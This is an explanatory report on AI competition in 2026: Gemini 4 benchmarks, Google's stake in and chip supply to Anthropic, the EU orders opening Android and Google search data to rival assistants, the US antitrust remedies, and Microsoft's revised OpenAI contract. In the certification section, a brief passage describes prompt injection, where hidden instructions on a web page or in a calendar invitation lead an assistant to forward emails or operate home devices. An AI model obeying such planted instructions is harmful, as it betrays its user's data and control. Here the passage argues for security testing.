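When Google fell behind for the second time, it had a unified lab and a good chatbot. In May 2026 Pichai promised a major model for June, but Mills (2026) recounts in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that it never came out. Google kept releasing smaller, cheaper models from its Flash line while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. Mills attributes the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind.

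Senior researchers were also leaving. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. On August 5 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Dean left to co-found a research company, Discovery Loop, with three other Google veterans. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete. Owning a platform gives Google computing power and distribution, but it can't stop researchers from leaving.

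Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results in reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work into a single index. The company covered three of the four models in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Index score | Standing on that date | Who could use it |
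|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Argon | 53 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Selected users |
| October 28 | Carbon | 59 | First | Selected users |
| November 18 | Neon | 61 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Developers and paying subscribers |

The scores aren't strictly comparable between dates. On a separate index for coding agents, for example, Carbon scored 59 in October and 55 in November. The ranking on any one date is more informative. In late 2026 Gemini 4 is one of the three best model families, close behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its lead in October lasted about three weeks at most.

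Google has caught up most noticeably in coding. Neon scored 59 in Google's coding program, Antigravity, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A one-point difference means little, but Neon cost much less to run. Artificial Analysis paid $6.86 per task for Neon, $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

Google's lower prices don't prove that the TPU lowers its costs, though they are consistent with a company making its own chips. Google sold Carbon at half price until the end of November, and profits from search could pay for discounts that an independent lab can't match. Argon's low cost per task was due entirely to cheap tokens, the word fragments developers charge for. It used 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, and would have cost more without the launch discount.

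Test scores may also overstate how good a model is. According to Mills, Bloomberg reported on the day of Argon's launch that some employees had found it lacking in internal use, and Google called this inaccurate.

### Why Google supplies and partly owns Anthropic

Anthropic, whose best model ranks above Google's, runs partly on Google's chips. Their relationship began in early 2023, when Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic, then a small lab. By March 2025 Google had invested more than $3 billion and owned 14% of the company, The New York Times reported from court filings. Anthropic's purchases of computing power from Google have since become far larger than those early investments.

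Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced the first very large order in October 2025. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement, also involving Broadcom, for the next generation of TPUs. inter.capital puts this agreement at about 3.5 gigawatts; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports the dollar figures from the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

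| Date of agreement | What Anthropic gets | Size |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TPUs through Google Cloud | Up to 1 million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars; over a gigawatt in 2026 |
| March 2026, amended through October | Hosting by Google Cloud, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| April 2026 | Next-generation TPUs from 2027 | Several gigawatts |
| In the November 2026 filing | More TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion |

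Some of these probably overlap, so the amounts shouldn't be added together. The $121.3 billion is a minimum, and Anthropic pays Google the difference if it uses less. Spread evenly, it comes to $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized revenue of about $123 billion (four times its latest quarterly figure).

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a share of the company's success but almost no say in the company's decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) projects that Google will hold 13.7% after the listing, which would be worth about $132 billion at the $965 billion valuation reported by inter.capital. The shares belong to a class without ordinary votes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held "primarily" by strategic business partners. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the general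 vote, and a separate trust can choose most of the board.

Google may provide Anthropic with much more funding. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Google can also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains that any purchase would reduce a separate Google financing facility by the same amount.

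Anthropic gets chips during a shortage, money to pay for them and another sales channel. Google Cloud offers Claude to its business customers, as Amazon and Microsoft do, and Anthropic pays each of them a fee. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic keeps some bargaining power by running its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD as well as Google. It describes all this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", as quoted in Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

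Google spreads the cost of designing TPUs over more chips and gains a demanding customer whose example may persuade others to leave Nvidia. The arrangement also protects Google if Claude beats Gemini, because Google would still earn money from the hosting, the sales fee and the shares. Google made a similar arrangement with Dean's new company, in which Alphabet is a founding investor and to which it will supply computing power.

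Google funds Anthropic, which spends heavily on Google's cloud, so some of the money returns to Google. Cen and colleagues note that such circular financing can inflate market values. But Anthropic doesn't rely only on its suppliers' money. Sean reports that it had revenue of $17.0 billion between July and September and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Alphabet tells its investors little about the arrangement. A comparison in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) implies that Alphabet's filings this year don't name Anthropic as an investment or as a cloud customer.

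To win chip customers, Google has also guaranteed rent on data centers it doesn't own. By July 2026 it had agreed to cover up to $44 billion, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). Google promises to pay if a tenant doesn't, which makes it easier for a young data center company to borrow, and the site then fills up with TPUs. The guarantees cost Google little while demand for AI is strong. If demand fell sharply, Google would have to pay other companies' rent just as its own cloud revenue shrank. In the second quarter of 2026, Google also reported its first revenue from selling TPU hardware directly, according to *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026).

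### When Gemini and Claude need the same chips

Google can't use the TPUs that Anthropic rents to train or run Gemini. When capacity is short, Google has to choose among its own researchers, its consumer products and its cloud customers, and it has already rationed Meta's use of Gemini. Neither Mills nor Nolan blames a lack of chips for the delay of the flagship Gemini model, so there is no clear sign that sales to Anthropic held Gemini back. But Anthropic's orders are large enough to limit the computing capacity left for Google DeepMind in the coming years.

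Google also has a conflict in sales. It earns hosting revenue and a fee when a business chooses Claude on Google Cloud, but keeps the whole price when the business chooses Gemini. Google Cloud can profit from either choice, while Google DeepMind benefits only from Gemini sales. Kavukcuoglu and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, both report to Pichai, who has to settle such disputes.

The contracts affect whether Google would gain by treating Claude worse. In the earlier foreclosure example, the platform owner earned $3 on each of a rival's customers and $10 on each of its own, so driving the rival's customers away was profitable if more than 30% of them switched to the owner's product. If Anthropic makes a profit of $4 on each customer, Google's 13.7% stake means it would lose about 55 cents more for each one who left, which raises the break-even share to about 35%. Zou's survey gives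 a rough estimate that only 27% of people who left Claude would move to Gemini, and on that estimate Google would earn more by not treating Claude worse.

The minimum payment could reverse that result. If Anthropic's use fell below the minimum, it would owe Google the same amount however many customers it lost. Google would then be risking only the 55 cents, and the break-even share would drop to about 5%. That looks unlikely while Anthropic is still buying as much capacity as it can. Google would also risk later orders and the trust of every other cloud customer that competes with it.

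Outsiders can't check whether Google has promised Anthropic equal treatment. The 33 exhibits to the October filing include Anthropic's financing agreements with Google, though the revenue targets are blacked out. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits lists no hosting contract with Google Cloud. Any terms on who gets the chips first in a shortage would most naturally be in that contract.

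## The orders to open Android and Google Search to rival AI services

Public authorities have begun to set the terms on which rival AI services can use Android and Google Search. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted two binding orders. One requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and the other requires it to share some of its search data with rival search engines, including some chatbots. In the United States, a federal judge has restricted the contracts through which Google gets Gemini and its search engine onto phones.

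### How the Digital Markets Act works

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates as controlling an important route between businesses and users. Under ordinary competition law, an authority has to prove that a company abused its position, and the court cases can take years. The Commission fined Google over its Android contracts in 2018, but the EU's highest court did not confirm the fine, by then €4.125 billion, until July 2, 2026, as PPC Land reported. The DMA's obligations took effect for Google on a fixed date, March 7, 2024, and the Commission can enforce them without proving that a particular practice harmed competition.

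Article 6(7) requires the owner of a designated operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Article 6(11) requires a designated search engine to share anonymized data with rivals on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google is the only gatekeeper for search engines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026).

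These obligations are brief, so the Commission can spell out what a company must do to meet them. Under the procedure described in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission publishes draft measures within three months, takes comments, and adopts a final decision within six. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but it carries no fine and doesn't establish that the company broke the law. If Google then fails to carry out the measures, the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

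### What an assistant needs from Android

Suppose someone opens a message proposing dinner at a restaurant on Friday at eight and tells the phone, "Book the table in this message." The assistant has to hear the request, work out what "this message" refers to, operate a booking app, and have enough computing resources for all of this. The Commission groups Android's features into the same four stages, which it calls invocation, context, actions and resources. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) uses the Commission's draft measures of April to describe what Google reserved for Gemini at each stage.

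Invocation is the way a user calls up an assistant. Gemini responds to "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, because a dedicated processor monitors the microphone continuously. Google didn't let other companies use that processor for their own wake words. It also reserved the long press on the home button or navigation handle for its own tools, which can then read what is on the screen. A user who preferred a rival would typically have to open its app and copy in the message on the screen.

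At the context stage, the assistant needs the restaurant and time from the screen, and should also check whether the user is free on Friday. Android has a central store, AppSearch, where apps can place data for an assistant to search. Access comes with the role of default assistant, which only one app can hold at a time, so a user could give it to a rival only by taking it from Gemini. Google's Magic Cue feature also uses such data to offer suggestions before the user asks, for example by showing a flight number during a conversation about the trip.

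Gemini can make the booking in two ways. If the booking app's developer has described the app's functions in a form Android can read, Gemini can request a table directly, giving the restaurant, time and number of guests. Otherwise, a tool called Computer Control can open the app in a separate virtual window and work through its screens as a person would. Scott Morton found that only Gemini could use these methods. A rival could recommend a restaurant, but the user would have to make the booking.

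The last stage is access to the phone's computing resources. A small model on the phone can interpret a message quickly and offline, without sending private text to a data center. Scott Morton writes that Google reserved AICore, the system service that hosts its small Gemini Nano models, for its own services. But the Commission says Gemini Nano was already available to others and that the order adds a guarantee of equal performance. The larger gap may be for rivals' own models, which didn't have the same access to the phone's hardware as Google's. An assistant also needs permission to keep working in the background, or a booking could stall when the user opens another app.

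A rival with a better model still cannot complete this task if Android denies it access to any of these stages. Scott Morton calls the effect "substantial foreclosure", though not absolute, since anyone can install a rival as an ordinary app. Most of what people now ask assistants to do needs none of these features, which helps explain how ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without them. Rivals' disadvantage grows as people expect assistants to act for them as well as answer questions.

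### What Google has to open, and when

The eleven features appear in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its explanation of the Android order.

| Stage | Feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Invocation | Always-on detection of a wake word | No |
| Context | Central access to app data on the phone | Yes |
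| Context | Context-aware intelligence, including suggestions | Yes |
| Context | Live input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Direct use of functions inside apps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Yes |
| Actions | Control of system settings | Yes |
| Resources | Google's models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Rivals' own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Running in the background | No |

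The April draft had thirteen features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the final order, counts twelve of them as kept because it lists access to Google's own apps separately. The Commission includes that access under the use of functions inside apps, and names Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. The Commission dropped the thirteenth feature, proactive suggestions, but rivals will still be able to offer their own suggestions under context-aware intelligence.

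Google has to provide the features in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It has until August 1, 2028, with Android 19, to let several assistants listen for different wake words at the same time. The draft would have required most of the changes by January 1, 2027. The extra seven months prolong Gemini's advantage while its users' histories build up.

Access must be free and available on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as Google's. Google can't require a rival to become the default assistant first, or make the rival's settings more cumbersome than Gemini's. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features for its own services, it must offer the function to rivals at the same time. Users decide which assistants get access.

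Phone makers can still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for the position. The order gives rivals the means to compete with Gemini on a phone but doesn't ensure that they are installed or made the default, and experiments on web search suggest that many people never reconsider the default. A rival may need its own deals with phone makers, or a product good enough that people seek it out. Because ChatGPT already has users, it is better placed to benefit than a new European assistant.

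Scott Morton expects the rules to attract AI companies and investors to Europe because a new assistant could count on access to every Android phone there. That is plausible for companies whose main obstacle is access to the phone, but the rules don't help them pay for computing power. She also made her prediction before the final order, which has later deadlines and a more detailed certification scheme.

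### Whether certification gives control back to Google

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards, but it can't add commercial conditions. It must publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1, when it must also begin accepting applications. Google must decide on each application within four weeks, so a company that applies on May 1 should have an answer by May 29, two months before the deadline for opening the features. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google.

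*Keeping the Gate* argues that the scheme gives Google back much of the control that the Commission had set out to remove. The restricted features are among the most valuable. In the dinner example, a user could call up an uncertified assistant and show it the message, but the assistant couldn't search the central store of app data or operate the booking app. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if there is "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously harm users, but the order doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Several conditions are hard to measure, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

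According to the commentary, the scheme is also inconsistent with a March 2025 decision in which the Commission told Apple how to open iPhones to other companies' connected devices. The Commission wrote in that decision that a gatekeeper can't choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7) or exclude others merely because it doesn't trust them.

But an AI assistant can do more damage than a pair of headphones, because it reads text written by strangers and acts with the user's permissions. A restaurant's web page could contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails, and an assistant booking a table there might follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user's consent offers little protection, since someone who lets an assistant book tables can't foresee the attack. This gives the Commission a good reason to treat assistants differently from headphones.

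Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a statement quoted by PPC Land that phone makers already help vet AI assistants, and that the order gives outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards". That is hard to reconcile with the certification scheme, which covers screen automation and access to stored app data. The objection is stronger for live input from the microphone, camera and screen, because Google can't require certification for it. Rivals must still meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google.

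The security risk justifies testing assistants, but not giving Google so much control over the tests. Google gains users if a rival fails or has to wait, and its own assistant has the same weakness. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate devices in someone's home. It would be better for an outside body that Google doesn't appoint to apply the same published tests to Gemini and its rivals. The order requires objective and non-discriminatory conditions, but lets Google write them first and approve the other certifiers.

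Suspension could be especially damaging. If Google suspended a rival's screen automation for three weeks over a suspected attack, users whose bookings stopped working might switch to Gemini and not return once Google restored access. Google would need some power to suspend access in a real emergency, so the important safeguard is a quick review by someone outside the company. Review by an appeals body that Google appoints is a weaker safeguard.

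Rivals may also struggle to prove unequal treatment. Under the draft, Google would have had to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports as they came due. The final order requires this automatically only for the last report on each feature, and the Commission has to ask for the others. It also requires fewer specific programming interfaces, which outsiders can test, and more often lets Google choose how to achieve a required result. *Keeping the Gate* predicts that the Commission will have to investigate more as a result. The looser wording has an advantage, though, because an interface specified in 2026 might be out of date by the time Android 18 arrives.

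### Which chatbots can get Google's search data

The second order covers records of what people type into Google Search, which results they see, the ranking of those results, and what they click. A rival can use these records to learn which pages satisfy which requests. The records matter for chatbots because many chatbots look up current information on the web before they answer.

Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but few companies wanted it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google released the data once a quarter, so the records were on average four and a half months old when a buyer received them. The Commission found that Google's method removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Any search engine receives many common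 queries, such as those about tomorrow's weather, but it may have few records of the unusual ones that were missing from Google's data.

The new method focuses on hiding who searched. Google has to remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's queries. It also drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. It then generalizes the remaining details until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, or at least 29,000 for 95% of users. A search for "quiet vegan restaurant open late Ghent" could qualify for sharing even if only one person ever typed it, whereas the old rule required 30 people to have typed those exact words.

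Google objects that this isn't adequate anonymization. The Commission accepts that some risk of identifying people remains after the technical steps, and relies on contracts to make that risk insignificant. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before receiving any data and at least once a year afterward. These rules should deter a legitimate company from misusing the data, but they would help much less if hackers stole it, so Google's concern has some basis. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision sooner if tests reveal a weakness.

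The conditions for recipients are in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. An AI chatbot can qualify if it offers web search and meets these requirements:

- It has provided search in the EU for at least two years, or its company is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- Its search service has had at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year.
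- It isn't under EU sanctions or under the control of a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks.
- It processes the data in the European Economic Area or under equivalent protection.

Read literally, the first condition excludes older companies that added search less than two years ago. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024, so it reaches the two-year mark just before the data becomes available. Anthropic, founded in 2021, added web search to Claude in 2025 and may have to wait until 2027. A well-funded start-up founded in 2025 could qualify sooner if it had enough users.

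Recipients can use the data to interpret queries, choose which pages to index and rank results. They can't use it to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results. A chatbot developer can therefore use the data to improve the system that finds web pages for its model, but not the model itself. Each recipient can get data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days.

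Google can charge for the additional cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. In exceptional cases the order allows a higher margin, for example when the recipient's search service is large enough to meet the DMA's thresholds for gatekeepers. OpenAI might fall into this group.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports the data-sharing approach because it should lower the barrier created by Google's scale. Research on Bing suggests that the gains may be small for companies that already have plenty of data. Smaller search engines have more to learn from the data but are less able to use it. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, Bing and DuckDuckGo are likely to benefit before European companies such as Ecosia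 and Qwant, which would first have to build more of their own technology. An order against Google could therefore help Microsoft, another platform owner.

### Google's challenge in the EU courts

Google challenged both orders at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google announced the appeals on September 29, 2026. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said people use Search for "their most personal questions" and that sharing those queries without adequate safeguards would do irreversible harm. Google also says Android is already open to other services.

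An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision, so Google also asked the court for interim measures. In its statement in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), Google justifies that request only for search data, the more urgent of the two cases. Unless the court suspends the search order, Google has to start sharing data in January 2027, while the main case continues. It couldn't take back data that rivals had already received. The Android changes aren't due until the summer.

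### The American case and its treatment of Gemini

The US has no law like the DMA, so the government had to prove that Google broke antitrust law. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 2020 over the contracts that made Google the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Google paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches covered by their agreement, and required makers of certified Android phones to preinstall Google Search. Mehta found that these arrangements denied rivals the users they needed to improve.

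By the 2025 remedies hearings, much of the argument was about AI. At the 2023 trial, no witness had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. Two years later, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time, and attributed the drop to AI. The court also heard that Google had begun paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini.

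In his remedies ruling of September 2025, Mehta drew two conclusions from this change. The first was that Google might use its old methods to control the new market, so the remedies had to cover Gemini even though the case was about search. The second was that companies such as OpenAI had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way that traditional search engines hadn't for years. He saw that as a reason to be cautious, and he rejected the government's proposal to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

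The final judgment, issued in December 2025, bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't refuse to license its Play app store to a phone maker that declines to install Gemini, or stop a partner from also offering a rival assistant. It can still pay for preinstallation and default placement, but default placement contracts can last no more than one year. Google could therefore pay Samsung to preinstall Gemini, but Samsung could still install ChatGPT or Perplexity as well.

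The one-year limit lets rivals bid again each year, though few can afford to outbid Google. Mehta allowed the payments partly because browser makers and phone companies depend on them. The ban on exclusivity may help an independent lab more than the chance to buy the default, since people can use several assistants and a place beside Gemini costs less than replacing it.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including generative AI companies, and to supply them with search results for a limited time. Unlike the European remedy, the American one gives rivals information from Google's web index as well as records of what users do. But it doesn't require Google to open Android's wake-word processor, central app data or screen automation to other assistants. If Google makes the European changes only in Europe, Americans will still have to do tasks such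 as booking a restaurant table themselves when their preferred assistant can't.

Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google gave notice of its appeal on January 16. Google wants the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the finding of an illegal monopoly. Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* explains that Google asked Mehta to suspend data sharing, but not the other measures, during the appeal. Google argued that it couldn't recover trade secrets once competitors had them, even if it won the appeal.

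MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Mehta declined to pause the order immediately because nobody could yet assess the harm while the license terms, privacy safeguards and list of qualified competitors were far from settled. That reasoning leaves room for a new request once those details exist. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February 2026, which lets it seek tougher remedies than Mehta imposed.

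## Microsoft: from exclusive rights to OpenAI's models to models of its own

Google had capable language models in 2022 but hesitated to release them. Microsoft had nothing comparable and relied on OpenAI, in which it had invested since 2019. In February 2023, Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing while Google was still testing Bard. Microsoft therefore depended on its contract with OpenAI for the core of its AI products, and the two companies rewrote that contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Microsoft now trains its own models, called MAI, and also offers Anthropic's, but OpenAI still accounts for most of its AI revenue.

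### Three versions of the contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technologies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. The license excluded AGI, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given pre-AGI technology. Part of the $1 billion could also return to Microsoft through OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

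Microsoft later raised its commitment to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the company's filing. It also gained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which it used in its Copilot assistants and sold to other companies through Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI seek new computing power from other providers but kept a right of first refusal on each new contract.

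The October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The table compares the 2019 deal with the terms in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to a model.

| | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
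| Cloud | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | OpenAI can buy computing power anywhere, but its API stays on Azure until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud; they normally ship first on Azure |
| Rights to models | Microsoft is the preferred partner for "pre-AGI" technology | Exclusive until AGI; license to models and products through 2032 | License through 2032, no longer exclusive |
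| Revenue share | None announced | OpenAI pays Microsoft until a panel verifies AGI; Microsoft also pays OpenAI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Equity | $1 billion investment with capped returns | About 27%, worth $135 billion | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
| If OpenAI reaches AGI | The license doesn't cover it | Exclusivity and the revenue share end; the license to models continues | Payments continue |

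In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

### What the AGI clause would have done

The exclusion of AGI became a bigger threat to Microsoft as the models improved. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early to get out of the contract (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and whether a system meets that definition is very much open to dispute.

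*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could receive. The test made an early declaration harder but had little to do with the systems' abilities. A model that outperformed people at most jobs might earn little if competition drove down prices, while a much weaker one could earn $100 billion from advertising.

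From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This protected Microsoft from an opportunistic declaration, but a justified one would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including new research on how to train later models. Microsoft would have kept the models' parameters and the code for running and adapting them, so it could have gone on selling the models it had and any later ones that OpenAI released before 2033.

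Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The April terms don't mention the panel, and neither the payments nor the license now depends on a judgment about AGI.

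### The limit on Microsoft's computing power

The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", limits on the scale of training. OpenAI described these limits, which The Decoder called strict, as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would have affected only training runs well beyond the frontier of 2025.

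Neither company published a number. They also didn't explain whether the limit applied to the size of the data center or to the total amount of calculation. A rough estimate for MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's largest known model, still gives an idea of the scale. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, or about 3.3 million seconds. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total was

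16,000 × 3.3 million × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The research group Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about ten times that amount. On this estimate, the thresholds wouldn't have restricted MAI-Base-2 even if Microsoft had built it with OpenAI's methods. Microsoft probably gained much more from permission to compete than it lost from the limits.

### How OpenAI's deal with Amazon strained the contract

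In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon's cloud became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for teams of AI agents. Under the October terms, OpenAI could offer finished products on any cloud, but its API had to stay on Azure. A platform for agents is hard to classify under these terms because a business buys it as a product but builds its own agents on it, and each agent works by sending a long series of requests to a model. If those requests counted as API use, they had to run on Azure.

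Foley (2026) recalls in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The April amendment removed the problem by letting OpenAI sell all its products anywhere. OpenAI already had agreements with Google's and Amazon's clouds, so Foley sees the change partly as Microsoft formally approving what was already happening.

OpenAI could now sell its models through clouds other than Azure, as its closest rival, Anthropic, already did. Anthropic sold Claude through all three of the largest clouds and got nearly half its revenue that way. Exclusivity had helped Azure by making OpenAI's models harder to buy. A company with its data on AWS could buy Claude there, but to use OpenAI's API it had to set up an Azure account or deal with OpenAI directly.

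Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales and no longer risked losing income if OpenAI reached AGI. In exchange, it accepted a cap on what OpenAI pays. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and the cap is secret. Suppose the cap is $40 billion. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $40 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $8 billion a year and reach the cap after five years. If revenue started at that level and doubled every year, Microsoft would receive $8 billion, then $16 billion, and reach the cap halfway through the third year. The cap therefore costs Microsoft most if OpenAI does very well, but then Microsoft's shares in OpenAI should also gain value.

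Foley's colleagues at the research firm Directions on Microsoft disagree somewhat about the reason for the change. Wes Miller thinks it should ease regulators' concerns about lock-in, and that it also acknowledges that neither company clearly leads the market any more. David Berry emphasizes that Microsoft can now choose the best model for each purpose, while OpenAI has to compete for a place on every cloud. Losing exclusivity hasn't visibly hurt Azure, whose growth rose from 41% in the fiscal year that ended in June to 48% in the following quarter. But OpenAI's own spending on Azure contributes to that growth, so it doesn't clearly show whether other customers still prefer Microsoft's cloud.

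### Why Microsoft trains its own models

Microsoft trains its own models partly because of the cost of running OpenAI's, even though it can use those through 2032 without paying a share of its sales. A large model uses a lot of computing power even for a small job, such as writing a formula in Excel, and Microsoft has hundreds of millions of customers who do small jobs all day.

Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* introduced seven MAI models in June 2026. The best at reasoning was MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized model that people preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's own blind comparisons. MAI-Code-1-Flash, which Microsoft designed for its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, is much smaller and uses 5 billion parameters at a time. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* described how engineers had trained the coding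 model further for Excel, where they found it as good as GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and cheaper to run.

On the earnings call that month, Microsoft (2026) reported that using its own image model in PowerPoint cut processor costs by up to 84%. It also reported getting 40% more work per watt by running MAI models on its Maia 200 chip, which it is designing together with the models. These are the company's own figures, and they mostly cover narrow, frequent tasks. They are good evidence for replacing a large model in those tasks, but they don't show that MAI models can do everything OpenAI's can.

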